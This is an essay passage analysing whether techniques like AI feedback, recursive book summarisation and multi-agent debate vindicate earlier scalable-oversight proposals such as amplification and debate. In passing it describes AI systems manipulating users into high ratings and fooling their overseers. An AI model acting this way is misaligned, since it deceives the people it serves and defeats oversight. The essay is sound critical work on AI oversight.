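# Counting partial or degenerate implementations as vindication of an AI oversight proposal

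## The oversight proposals and what they promised

An oversight proposal describes how people could supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Researchers published several between about 2016 and 2022, including amplification, debate and process-based supervision. At the time, developers could run almost none of them in full. They have since built techniques that resemble these proposals, and some work well. People often count a technique's success as vindication of the proposal it resembles, meaning evidence that one of the proposal's claims is true.

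One example is AI feedback, a kind of training in which a model, not a person, judges which outputs are better. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* describes a version in which no person labels any output as harmful. A language model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a written list of principles, and the developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers, and the developers use its preferences for a further round of training.

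Young (2026), in *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, links this technique to the 2018 paper on amplification, describes that line of work as bootstrapping alignment through recursive supervision, and writes that AI feedback "can be seen as a tractable instance" of it. Young claims no more than that, and warns that the values a model's judgements bring out may not be the true ones. But once AI feedback counts as an instance of amplification, it is easy to infer that amplification was right because AI feedback works. Whether that follows depends on what amplification was supposed to do, which was much more than have a model grade answers.

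### Work that the supervisor cannot check

A machine learning system needs a training signal, which indicates how well it is doing. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go. A person can demonstrate or judge image labelling and driving. But no single person can design a transit system or manage the security of a large computer network, or take in enough to judge whether a machine did so well. Christiano and colleagues call such tasks "beyond human scale". Waiting for results is possible in principle, but in their transit example each new data point takes ten years.

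The difficulty is sharpest in reinforcement learning, where a system tries out actions and adjusts to collect more of a numerical reward. If no program can compute the reward, developers can have people judge samples of behaviour and train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. Its predictions then serve as the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes this as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. But a reward model can miss whatever its human judges missed, and if they cannot check the work, training favours work that looks good to them. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is a reasonable stand-in for long-term benefit until a system optimises hard for it, when manipulating users into giving high ratings works as well as serving them.

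Most of the proposals respond by strengthening the supervisor. Process-based supervision instead changes what the supervisor looks at.

### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means making an overseer more capable, typically by letting it call many copies of a model on parts of a question. Distillation means training one efficient model to reproduce what a slower, stronger system does. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed running the two in a loop. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines this loop using Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. M is then repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M).

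Suppose the question is which of two transit designs a city should build. A small question tree, adapted from the one that Christiano and colleagues give, might look like this:

- Which design is better?
  - Which is more useful?
    - Which groups of riders does each design serve badly?
    - How much traffic can each carry at its bottlenecks?
  - Which costs less?
    - What did comparable projects cost to build?
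    - What will maintenance cost over time?
  - What could go wrong with each?

A person, H, receives the top question, writes the three questions beneath it and gives each to a copy of the current model, X. The answers might show that one design serves more riders but costs more, while the other has a risky tunnel. H has to decide how much money the extra riders justify and how much risk is acceptable. No external measure defines a good answer, so the objective exists only in how H splits the question and weighs the replies. X then trains on the question and the final answer, and is meant to learn those value judgements along with the skill.

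The deeper levels of the tree come from earlier rounds. At the start X answers at random, so H ignores it and X learns to copy the few answers that H can give alone. H can then break slightly harder questions into pieces that X has learned to handle, and X learns those harder questions too. At each point the team of H and several copies of X is modestly better than X by itself, and X chases it. If H consults *k* copies each time and distillation loses nothing, then after *n* rounds X approximates a team of

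1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹

people. With three sub-questions each, ten rounds give a team of 29,524.

Christiano and colleagues use the question tree only for training, and they expected that the trained model might solve problems quite differently, perhaps by treating them as a whole. So a model trained by amplification need not split up questions when it runs, and a system that does split them up may not have been trained this way.

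*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of Christiano's scheme, compares the loop to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program. In AlphaGo Zero, a neural network suggests moves, a search procedure uses the network to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict what the search would choose. The comparison explains how a system can improve by imitating a slower version of itself. It applies less well to safety, because a task like writing a transit plan has no equivalent of the rules that decide who won a game of Go.

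Christiano had described the idealised limit of the process in 2016. In it, a person has a machine that answers every question exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. The person consults a copy of themselves, who consults another copy, and so on without end. He called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but it specifies what the trained model ought to approximate, which is the conclusions a person would reach after unlimited delegation to copies of themselves. Christiano was unsure how well real versions would do. He thought a more guarded person at the root would make the system more likely to respect that person's interests, but also less capable.

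*Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, puts the goal as AI assistants that are competitive with unaligned alternatives and that only try to help their operators. Being competitive is a capability claim. Only trying to help is the safety claim, and without it there would be little reason to prefer this scheme to ordinary training. In a comment of 2018 Christiano rested the hope that the result is aligned, roughly that it tries to do what its overseers want, on three conditions:

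1. Amplification preserves alignment. If the copies of the model are trying to help, so is the larger system that a person builds out of them.
2. Distillation preserves alignment, as long as the overseer is "smart enough" relative to the model in training.
3. Amplification yields an overseer that is smart enough in this sense.

Christiano allowed that a similar property might take the place of alignment, such as corrigibility, which roughly means that a system leaves people in control and able to correct it. The argument has the form of a proof by induction. It starts with something aligned, shows that each round preserves the property, and concludes that the end product has it. This is demanding because both halves of every round must preserve the property. Amplification could fail if individually harmless answers added up to a harmful plan. Distillation could fail if X found answers that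 fooled the overseer, which is why the overseer's ability matters. Christiano expected almost all of the difficulty to lie in one of the two halves, but did not commit to which. He also thought that training of this general form was likely to appear even if nobody read his work.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification* also requires, for capability, that at least some human experts be able to reach arbitrarily high ability by delegating, given enough time, memory and helpers of similar intelligence. This is an empirical assumption about people and the structure of hard problems.

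### The neighbouring ideas

Factored cognition means solving a hard task by breaking it into small, mostly independent tasks. *Factored Cognition*, from Ought, the non-profit that did most to develop the idea, introduces it with a thought experiment in which you have fifteen minutes to answer a question but can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy also has fifteen minutes and can delegate in the same way. The contributors "don't know the big picture". This condition is called context isolation, and it means that whoever solves a sub-task sees only that sub-task. Contributors communicate only through questions and answers, so an overseer can inspect everything that passes between them, and no single contributor builds up hidden knowledge of the whole. Ought meant factored cognition to supply the amplification half of Christiano's loop. Without a training method around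 it, factored cognition has no bearing on the alignment of a finished model.

Recursive reward modelling applies the loop to evaluation. A user trains a first agent with an ordinary reward model, and that agent then helps the user judge the next one's work. Leike and colleagues imagine an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading each draft would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. The scheme assumes that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The helpers must also cover every aspect that matters, since the new agent may change a neglected aspect in any way. Leike and colleagues call their method an instance of iterated amplification, and leave open whether one agent's mistakes grow in the next.

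*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge has to follow only this one line of argument, not survey all the others. In a formal analogy, a judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, feasible computation) can settle problems in the class NP by checking a single answer, but can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger, by watching perfect debaters. With human judges, the proposal depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues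 treat as a matter for experiment.

Process-based supervision trains a system on judgements of the steps it takes or proposes, rather than on outcomes. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) compares this to engineers' trust in the James Webb Space Telescope, which rested on their understanding of its modules and deployment plan because they had no record of similar telescopes to rely on. The capability claim is that AI could then help with decades-long forecasts or policy decisions, where outcome data are scarce or come too late. The safety claim is that the system has no outcome measure to game, which Ought calls "safety by construction". The steps can be pieces of reasoning or, in another version, actions that a supervisor approves in foresight. With current language models, the obvious place to look for steps is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before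 its answer.

### Why nobody could run them

When the early proposals appeared, models were too weak to do the sub-tasks. Amplification requires a model that can give an at least slightly useful answer to a question like "What will maintenance cost over time?" Christiano and colleagues instead used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and gave their model statements of two to eight symbols. They also replaced the human who splits up the questions with a hand-written algorithm.

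Within those limits, the method did well. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of decompositions, while direct training needed tens of millions of examples. This is decent evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside objective. It is no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, as Christiano and colleagues state. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) conceded that tasks beyond human scale were "too hard for a prototype project" and that the researchers had not yet used a human trainer. Irving and colleagues had the same problem with dialogue models, and ran their first debates over images of handwritten digits.

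The proposals would also take a lot of human time. The shortest-path problem alone took 24,000 calls to the decomposing algorithm. A person spending fifteen minutes on each call would need 6,000 hours, and Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to require many more. They trained a second model to predict the decomposer's choices, partly to reduce the human work, and Irving and colleagues suggested predicting the judge's verdicts for the same reason.

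There was little software to build on either. Ought wrote its own programs for recursive question-answering, among them Mosaic, Patchwork and Affable. It did not release a library for composing calls to language models until September 2022. Even *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a sympathetic summary, describes the scheme as a template whose two main procedures "rely on capabilities we don't yet have".

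Evidence about the proposals therefore had to come from small versions of them, or from techniques that other people built for their own purposes. The conclusions this evidence can support depend on which claim it addresses and whether the technique contains the proposal's distinguishing mechanism. That mechanism is the part of a proposal that its safety argument depends on and that ordinary training methods lack. The last column below is an interpretation of the proposals in those terms.

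| Proposal | Form | Capability claim | Safety claim | Distinguishing mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification and distillation | A person answers questions with help from copies of a model; the model learns to imitate the result; repeat | Matches the best AI that unsafe training could produce | The model only tries to help its operators, because every round preserves alignment | An aligned overseer, rebuilt each round from a person and the current model, that stays smart enough to supervise the next model |
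| Factored cognition | Many contributors each solve a small piece of a larger task | Small contributions can add up to sophisticated reasoning | People can inspect and supervise the reasoning, because all of it passes through explicit small steps | Context isolation |
| Recursive reward modelling | Agents that the user has already trained help to evaluate the next agent | Users can train agents on tasks whose results they could not evaluate alone | Each agent follows the user's intentions, if evaluation covers every aspect and errors do not accumulate | Evaluation help from agents that the user trained on simpler, narrower tasks |
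| Debate | Two agents argue before a human judge | Answers far beyond what the judge could work out or check alone | Honest argument is the winning strategy | An opponent whose reward comes from exposing flaws, where lying is harder than refuting a lie |
| Process-based supervision | Supervisors judge steps and give no reward for final results | Useful work on long-term tasks that lack outcome data | The system has no outcome measure to game | Approval of each step on its own merits, without optimisation for the final result |

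## What a success must show to vindicate a proposal

People rarely write out the reasoning that leads from a working technique to a vindicated proposal. Written out, it looks like this:

1. Proposal P includes the claim that systems of a certain design will have some property, such as only trying to help their operators.
2. Technique T is a version of P.
3. T succeeded.
4. So P was right.

The argument is good if T has the design P describes and "succeeded" means that T turned out to have the property. Even then, a single case supports a general claim but doesn't prove it. But "is a version of" and "succeeded" both have weaker meanings that are much easier to satisfy. T might count as a version of P only because the two share an outline, such as using models to help supervise other models. T might count as a success only because it scored well on a benchmark or many developers adopted it.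 It is easy to equivocate by accepting the premises in their weak sense, where they are plainly true, and then drawing a conclusion that needs the strong sense.

Suppose an engineer proposes building a bridge on sliding bearings so that it will survive earthquakes. Years later a firm builds a bridge with the same arches, and it carries heavy traffic well. If the firm left out the bearings, the bridge is no evidence about them. If the firm included them but no earthquake has come, the bridge shows that bearings don't stop a bridge from carrying traffic, which is worth knowing, but the engineer's claim was about earthquakes. A bridge without bearings that survives an earthquake counts, if anything, against the proposal, because it suggests that bridges may not need them. To test the claim, we need a bridge that has the bearings and has stood through an earthquake, and we would also want to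 know how ordinary bridges nearby fared.

"P was right" is also incomplete until someone says which claim P was right about. The oversight proposals made capability claims as well as safety claims, and a capability success can vindicate a capability claim. If many small contributions do add up to a good answer to a hard question, that supports the capability claim of factored cognition, but it doesn't show that people can supervise the reasoning.

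### How much a success should move belief

The comparison with ordinary bridges can be made exact. Let S be the safety claim and E the success that someone observed. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(S | E) = P(E | S) · P(S) / [P(E | S) · P(S) + P(E | not S) · P(not S)]

Here P(S) is how probable the claim seemed beforehand, P(E | S) is how likely the success was if the claim is true, and P(E | not S) is how likely it was if the claim is false. The ratio of the two likelihoods determines how far belief should move. If the success was equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and belief should not change, however impressive the success.

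The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real proposal. Someone initially gives the safety claim a probability of 0.20. A technique then does well on its tasks, a result this person considered 0.9 likely if the claim is true and 0.8 likely if it is false. The probability of the claim rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 0.22. If the system instead passes a direct test of the property, with likelihoods of 0.7 and 0.2, the probability rises to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.16), or about 0.47. The table also shows how the probability should change if the technique does badly or the system fails the test.

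| Observation | Likelihood if the safety claim is true | Likelihood if it is false | Ratio | Belief afterwards (from 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability success | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.22 |
| Capability failure | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| Direct test passed | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.47 |
| Direct test failed | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.09 |

The 0.8 is high because a system can score well without doing what people want, which is the problem the proposals were supposed to solve. Anyone who takes that problem seriously should expect many capability successes from unsafe methods. The two likelihoods still differ a little because some alignment failures also hurt performance. For example, an assistant that ignores its instructions will usually do badly at its tasks.

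A defender could argue for a bigger gap. If every round of amplification lost some alignment, perhaps the losses would accumulate until the system stopped working, and then good performance would be surprising unless the safety claim were true. Lowering the probability of good performance if the claim is false from 0.8 to 0.45 doubles the odds on the claim and takes belief to about 0.33. The argument is legitimate, but it needs a reason to think that a loss of safety would show up as a loss of performance, and there is little reason to think so for a system that has learned to please its overseer.

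It would take eleven independent capability successes at these odds to move belief as far as one passed test, and such successes usually aren't independent. If a technique works because the underlying models got better, the same improvement probably explains the next ten successes too.

The row for capability failure shows that a failure would have lowered belief from 0.20 to 0.11, a much larger change than the success produced. The person in the example gave success an overall probability of 0.82, so only a failure could have surprised them much. Someone who takes encouragement from each success should therefore have been ready to take more discouragement from each failure.

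Doubt about whether T is a version of P enters the same calculation. Suppose the system passes the direct test, but there is only an even chance that it contains the distinguishing mechanism. If it lacks the mechanism, suppose that it had a 0.5 chance of passing anyway, whether or not the claim about the mechanism is true. The likelihoods become

- 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.60 if the claim is true
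- 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 if the claim is false

and belief rises to 0.30 instead of 0.47. If the mechanism is certainly missing, both likelihoods are 0.5 and belief stays at 0.20. So even an excellent safety result can leave a proposal exactly where it was.

### A form that was likely to appear anyway

The more general a proposal is, the more easily a technique qualifies as a version of it. In the 2018 comment with his three conditions for alignment, Christiano described his loop as a framework so general that any procedure that makes an agent more capable can serve as amplification, and any that uses a strong expert to train an efficient agent can serve as distillation. Splitting a task into parts was his main candidate for amplification, but he saw many ways to do it and did not consider the human essential.

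Christiano was replying to one of the developers of recursive reward modelling, who had listed debate, factored cognition, recursive reward modelling and AlphaGo as instances of amplification and added, "It's not obvious to me what isn't." Christiano said that debate did not obviously fit the framework, although he and Geoffrey Irving thought that debate and amplification would probably both work or both fail. Factored cognition, he said, could supply the amplification step, but people might also study it for other reasons. He agreed that recursive reward modelling fitted, even though, as he understood it, its developers had arrived at it mostly independently.

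In the same comment, Christiano called it quite likely that training would take this form "even if people never read anything I write". He cited AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration, which had both appeared around the same time as his own work. In expert iteration, a slow search procedure acts as the expert and a neural network learns to imitate it. Christiano had meant the concept mostly as "an analysis tool rather than a flag planting exercise", a way to divide a hard problem into two smaller ones. He thought it had probably been naive to expect people to distinguish the analysis tool from a claim to credit, and he hoped he had not made it much harder for others to get credit for ideas that happen to fit the framework.

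AlphaGo Zero fits the framework closely, with its search as the amplification step, and it was a great success. But nobody treats that success as evidence that amplification produces aligned systems. The rules of Go determine who won, so there are no supervisor's wishes that the program could appear to satisfy while doing something else. It would have become just as strong whether or not amplification and distillation preserve alignment in systems that work for people, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

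AlphaGo Zero is an instance of the framework by Christiano's own definition, so a bad inference from it can't be blamed on a careless use of "is a version of". The framework specifies a form, but the hope for safety rests on three conditions that a system of that form may or may not meet. If people should have expected the form to appear whether or not the conditions hold, its appearance is not evidence that they do.

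A defender of amplification can reply that predicting the form of later training was informative. In 2016 it was unclear how developers would train advanced AI. They might have relied on hand-written objectives or only on imitating people. Christiano wrote that, compared with having no idea how anyone might train an aligned AI, the framework "really does narrow down the space of possibilities a lot". If later training did alternate between building a stronger system out of a model and teaching the model to match it, then he anticipated something that many others did not.

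This seems right, and it is a reason to trust Christiano's judgement about where machine learning was heading. It is also a reason to value the research questions that the framework produced, since a question such as whether distillation preserves alignment matters more if developers actually use distillation. But it earns less credit than it might, because AlphaGo Zero and expert iteration had already appeared when he wrote the comment, and a framework broad enough to include both of them and recursive reward modelling was likely to have some instances.

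Some of the credit might carry over to the safety claim, because someone who was right about the form may be right about other things. But Christiano only said he hoped the process would preserve alignment. He also expected one half of the loop to be very hard to get right, and trusting his judgement more means trusting that expectation more too.

### Did field theory vindicate the ether?

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about physics. Nineteenth-century physicists held that light is a wave in the ether, a medium filling all of space, and their theories predicted many results correctly. Physicists now explain those results with the electromagnetic field, without the ether. One can ask whether the success of field theory shows that the ether theorists were right all along.

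The question arose in a dispute about scientific realism, the view that when a theory has passed demanding tests, it is reasonable to believe that the world is much as the theory describes. In *Realism without the Real* (1984), the philosopher Larry Laudan summarises his objection from three years earlier that many past theories had impressive experimental support, although nothing in the world even roughly matches the things they postulated. The ether was one of his main examples.

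*In defense of convergent realism* (Hardin and Rosenberg 1982) had offered realists two replies. The simpler is to accept that a theory can be approximately true even though its central terms refer to nothing. Their example is Gregor Mendel's theory of inheritance. Nothing in a cell is a gene as Mendel understood it, but his laws about how traits pass to offspring are close to the truth. The bolder reply is that an old term refers to whatever now plays the same causal and explanatory role. On this account, as Laudan quotes them, "ether" "referred to the electromagnetic field all along".

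Laudan replied that this is far too tolerant. Aristotle explained why heavy bodies fall by saying that they seek their natural place, and Descartes explained it by vortices of matter. Both ideas explain much of what gravity explains in Newton's theory, so by the same rule both men were referring to gravitational attraction. But neither man's theory allowed for a force that acts at a distance, and the two theories share with Newton's only the claim that something makes heavy bodies fall.

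Laudan says the mistake is to confuse a shared explanatory agenda (the problems two theories are meant to solve) with a shared explanatory ontology (the things that exist according to them). If sharing an agenda were enough, we could find out what a theory refers to without looking closely at what its author asserted. His main objection is that if a theory can be highly successful while its account of the underlying structure is badly wrong, then success is not good evidence about that structure, and realists lose their reason to believe today's theories as well.

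The distinction between agenda and ontology applies well to oversight proposals. Two methods share an agenda if both try to supervise work that people cannot check and both use models to help. We can tell whether they also share a distinguishing mechanism only by looking at how each one works. Saying that amplification "was really about" whatever technique later succeeded repeats the claim about the ether and the field.

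The physics also illustrates the likelihood ratio. *The epistemic view of quantum states and the ether* says physicists had concluded that no electromagnetic measurement could reveal motion through the ether, but Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré still kept the idea of absolute rest. Einstein saw that physics did not need it. The field then "acquired its full autonomy", as the paper puts it, and needed no underlying medium. Measurements that would come out the same with or without a detectable ether cannot count in its favour, no matter how many there are.

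Hardin and Rosenberg do have a point, and Mendel is a better example of it than the ether. Later biologists kept something close to his laws but replaced his picture of the gene. It would be odd to give him no credit or to say that they had confirmed everything he believed, so it makes sense to give credit claim by claim. Laudan himself separates Mendel's laws from his theory when he asks what it could mean to call the theory approximately true.

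The comparison with the ether has limits. Ether theorists claimed that something exists, and they were wrong. An oversight proposal is a design, which may still work even if nobody has built it yet. The lack of a true instance therefore leaves a proposal untested, whereas physicists have given up the ether. A failure to vindicate a proposal also doesn't mean that the work on it was wasted. Votsis's *Taking up Space* takes the ether's removal from science as settled and separately asks whether discussing it was a waste of space. One can likewise think that the work on amplification was well worth doing and still doubt that anyone has shown its safety claim to be true.

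### Anticipations are easy to find

People who look for forerunners of a successful technique usually find some. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton studied "multiples", cases in which several scientists make the same discovery independently, sometimes years apart. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had listed about 150 of them in 1922. Merton argued that multiples occur because a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He noted that scholars had repeatedly rediscovered this explanation over several centuries.

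This is close to what Christiano expected of his own framework. If the tools of machine learning made a loop of amplification and distillation natural to try, several groups would try it, and later groups could have arrived at it independently. An earlier description of the loop would not show that its author had caused the later work, or that the author's reasons for wanting the loop were sound.

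Merton also gives some support to the opposite view. He counted independent discovery as a kind of confirmation, since several people are less likely than one to make the same mistake, though he added that this has sometimes happened. The convergence of AlphaGo Zero, expert iteration and recursive reward modelling is decent evidence that the loop is a good way to make systems more capable. But the groups converged only on a training method, since two of the three examples involved no claim about alignment.

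He also attached a caution to the word "inevitable". Historians know about the scientists who made a discovery, but usually not about the others who worked on the same problem and failed. Anyone looking back for proposals that anticipated a later technique faces a similar gap. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each of twenty proposals has a one in ten chance of loosely resembling whatever technique later succeeds. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one proposal will look prophetic is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 0.88. Finding such a proposal is therefore likely even if none of the twenty authors had any special insight.

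People also have a stake in being first. Merton collected cases of scientists who cared a great deal about priority, though their admirers had described them as indifferent to it. One biographer described the surgeon W. S. Halsted this way, but about twenty pages later the same book includes a letter about cocaine as an anaesthetic in which Halsted says, "I anticipated all of Schleich's work by about six years (or five)". Halsted may well have been right, but when he made the claim he already knew which work had turned out to matter. Knowing that makes it easy to overestimate how much of the later result an early one contained.

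The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead described the difficulty in 1916: "Everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." Molinsky's *Quotations in Context* gives the surrounding passage, in which Whitehead discusses the logical variable, a symbol that can stand for anything of a given kind. Aristotle and his successors came very near to the idea, but they confined themselves to four forms of proposition and so missed what it could do. Molinsky takes Whitehead to mean that the first person to state an idea is rarely the first to understand it precisely and completely.

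Oversight proposals often have a clear purpose before anyone can implement them adequately. Christiano knew what he wanted his training loop for, but he lacked models good enough to run it on interesting tasks. AlphaGo Zero's training loop worked very well, but on a task where Christiano's conditions for alignment did not matter.

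## Partial, degenerate and merely similar implementations

A technique can depart from a proposal in several ways, and only some of them stop its success from counting as vindication of the proposal. In a partial implementation, the proposal's distinguishing mechanism works, but at small scale, on easy tasks or with some components missing. A degenerate implementation fixes a setting so that the mechanism does nothing. A merely similar technique shares the proposal's outline or name but lacks the mechanism.

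In the bridge example, a footbridge on sliding bearings is a partial implementation. A bridge whose builders welded the bearings in place is a degenerate one, and a bridge with the same arches but no bearings is merely similar. If an earthquake comes, only the footbridge can show that the bearings work. The welded bridge is still useful as a comparison, because it differs from the proposed design only in that its bearings can't slide.

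To classify a technique:

1. Name the distinguishing mechanism. Read the proposal's safety argument and ask which part of the design the argument would fail without.
2. List the settings that control it. They may be numbers, such as how many sub-questions a person can ask, or choices, such as what earns an agent its reward.
3. Find the value of each setting at which the mechanism stops doing anything. At that value, the system produces the same outputs or the same training signal as some ordinary method.
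4. See where the technique sits. If it sits at that value, it is degenerate. If it sits anywhere else, it is at least partial. If it has no such setting, it is a resemblance.

Developers sometimes point out that their method resembles an earlier proposal. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes a method that uses experts in different fields, none of whom could verify a whole answer. They provide complementary labels, which identify a wrong answer instead of the right one. The paper acknowledges that this may look like iterated amplification "at a glance", but explains that the method divides up the experts and leaves the task whole. Its success would therefore not be evidence about whether decomposition works.

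### Turning the mechanism off

In the training loop of Christiano and colleagues, H puts *k* sub-questions to the current model X before answering a question Q. Now let *k* = 1, let the only sub-question be Q itself, and let H pass on the reply unchanged. Then

Amplify(X)(Q) = X(Q)

and the amplified system is just the model. Training doesn't help either, because X would be learning to predict its own answers. If *p* is the model's current distribution over answers and *r* is the distribution it might move to, its expected loss is

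−Σ *p*(*a*) log *r*(*a*)

which is smallest when *r* = *p*. Apart from random noise, the model stays where it is for as many rounds as anyone cares to run. Christiano and colleagues' key assumption is that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy, and here there is nothing to coordinate.

The mechanism needs sub-questions that are easier than Q and an overseer who decides what to make of the replies, so making more calls is not enough to restore it. Suppose H sends the whole of Q to ten copies and keeps the most common answer. This repeated sampling with a vote may well be more accurate than a single call, and X might improve by learning from it. But H contributes no judgement about what makes an answer good, and the vote reinforces whichever answer X was already most likely to give, including any mistake that most of the copies share.

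In debate, the reward is the setting to check. Suppose, as a simplification, that the judge gives Alice's case a score *v*ₐ and Bob's a score *v*ᵦ, and that Alice's reward is *v*ₐ − λ*v*ᵦ, with Bob's defined in the same way. At λ = 1 the game is zero-sum, so Alice gains as much by damaging Bob's case as by improving her own. At λ = 0 she gains nothing by exposing his mistakes, and if the two are copies of one model answering separately, the judge has two samples from that model to choose from.

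Let *p* be the probability that a sample is right, and *q* the probability that the judge picks the right one when only one is right. The judge ends up with a right answer with probability

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*q* = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)(2*q* − 1)

With *p* = 0.6, a judge who guesses (*q* = 0.5) does no better than a single sample, and a perfect judge reaches 0.84. All of the gain comes from the judge's own ability to tell good answers from bad ones. But debate was meant for questions where the judge lacks that ability, and the opponent was supposed to supply it. In much "multi-agent debate", the copies read each other's answers and revise their own. This makes the samples less independent but doesn't give either copy a reason to attack the other.

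An implementation can also remove the opposition by using only one debater. Researchers call this consultancy and use it as a baseline for debate. One model argues for an answer, and a weaker judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that ordinary use of a language model has the same structure, since a person usually reviews one model's answer. Its proposed protocol accepts an answer only if the answer passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through. These checks might make a single model's answers trustworthy, but the mechanism would be different from debate's, so debate would deserve little of the credit.

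### The toy tasks of 2018

Christiano and colleagues ran the whole loop, but on very easy tasks. Besides the shortest-path problem, these were applying a permutation many times, evaluating a chain of variable assignments, summing a function over inputs that match a pattern, and finding which label belongs to a connected group of points.

The permutation task shows how the training worked. A permutation σ is a fixed way of shuffling items, and a question might ask where item *x* ends up after 13 shuffles. The algorithm that stood in for H asked X where *x* would be after 6 shuffles, asked where the item in that position would be after 6 more, and looked up the last shuffle directly:

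σ¹³(*x*) = σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(*x*)))

X could learn to answer questions about 6 shuffles from answers about 3, and so on down to single look-ups, which always returned the correct result. Training began with 8 items and became harder whenever X predicted at least 85% of the answers in its data, up to 64 items. X needed about twice as much computation per question as a model trained on the correct answers.

The experiments implemented most of the mechanism. H and the current X formed the overseer, which improved as X improved and split questions into easier ones. X learned from the overseer without any outside reward. The experiments did not include a person, a question that called for value judgements, or a task whose answers nobody could check. They were therefore a partial implementation, and a good one for testing whether the loop runs at all.

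The experiments provide much less evidence about safety. The decompositions were correct by design, so the experiments could not show how a careless or biased overseer would affect the result. X also had no incentive to fool the overseer, since its training only rewarded matching the overseer's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead derive a reward from the amplified system and train X to maximise it. An answer that fooled the overseer could then earn a high reward, and only an experiment with this kind of training could test whether the overseer stays smart enough not to be fooled.

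### Summarising books in pieces

Three years later, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, tried a task with real people and real text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into passages, about 200 on average. The model summarised every passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. At each level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and the team trained the model on these examples and choices.

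This arrangement saved a great deal of work, because a labeller needed over 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. At the higher levels, people could judge a summary only because the model had already summarised the text beneath it, which is amplification's idea of using the current model to make a person more capable.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as an instance of iterated amplification with two exceptions: they used a fixed decomposition instead of a learned one, and they began training on the smallest pieces instead of the whole tree. They also skipped the final distillation, so no single model learned to turn a book directly into a summary. Christiano's original plan was to discard the tree after training, but this model depended on it every time it ran.

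A less conspicuous omission matters more for the safety claim. Labellers compared each summary only with the text the model had just received, which at the higher levels consisted of other summaries. If a lower-level summary left out a murder, a labeller at a higher level could not know, and would reward a faithful summary of the faulty material. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text with the model's help, but the models could not take in enough text at once and the arrangement would have complicated the work. As overseers, the labellers could therefore judge each step, but often could not judge whether the result was true to the book.

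"Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback" did properly evaluate the whole-book summaries. Two people read each of 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model could not have seen in training, and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%, but on average it did significantly worse than people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because mistakes accumulated as the model summarized its earlier summaries.

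Training on the whole tree did no better than training on one small branch at the start of each book. This is disappointing for amplification, because people relied most on the model's help at the higher levels. The result isn't decisive, though, because Wu and colleagues list poor tuning and noisy judgements among the possible causes and could not rule out a bug.

Some of the mistakes came from splitting the task itself. In *Pride and Prejudice* a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model saw only a short passage, with summaries of what came before, and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that some themes build up through details so small that any chapter summary would leave them out. They left open which tasks people can usefully decompose, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists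 this as an open question five years later.

This is a partial implementation of amplification, and the capability result is real. A defender can fairly say that the method let people train a model on work they had no time to check, but the training did not test whether they could have caught a model that was misleading them.

### Models that find faults

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, came closer to testing that. They trained a model to criticise summaries of short texts and gave its criticisms to people who were looking for flaws. For some texts, a person had written a deliberately misleading summary with a hard-to-spot flaw. People found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

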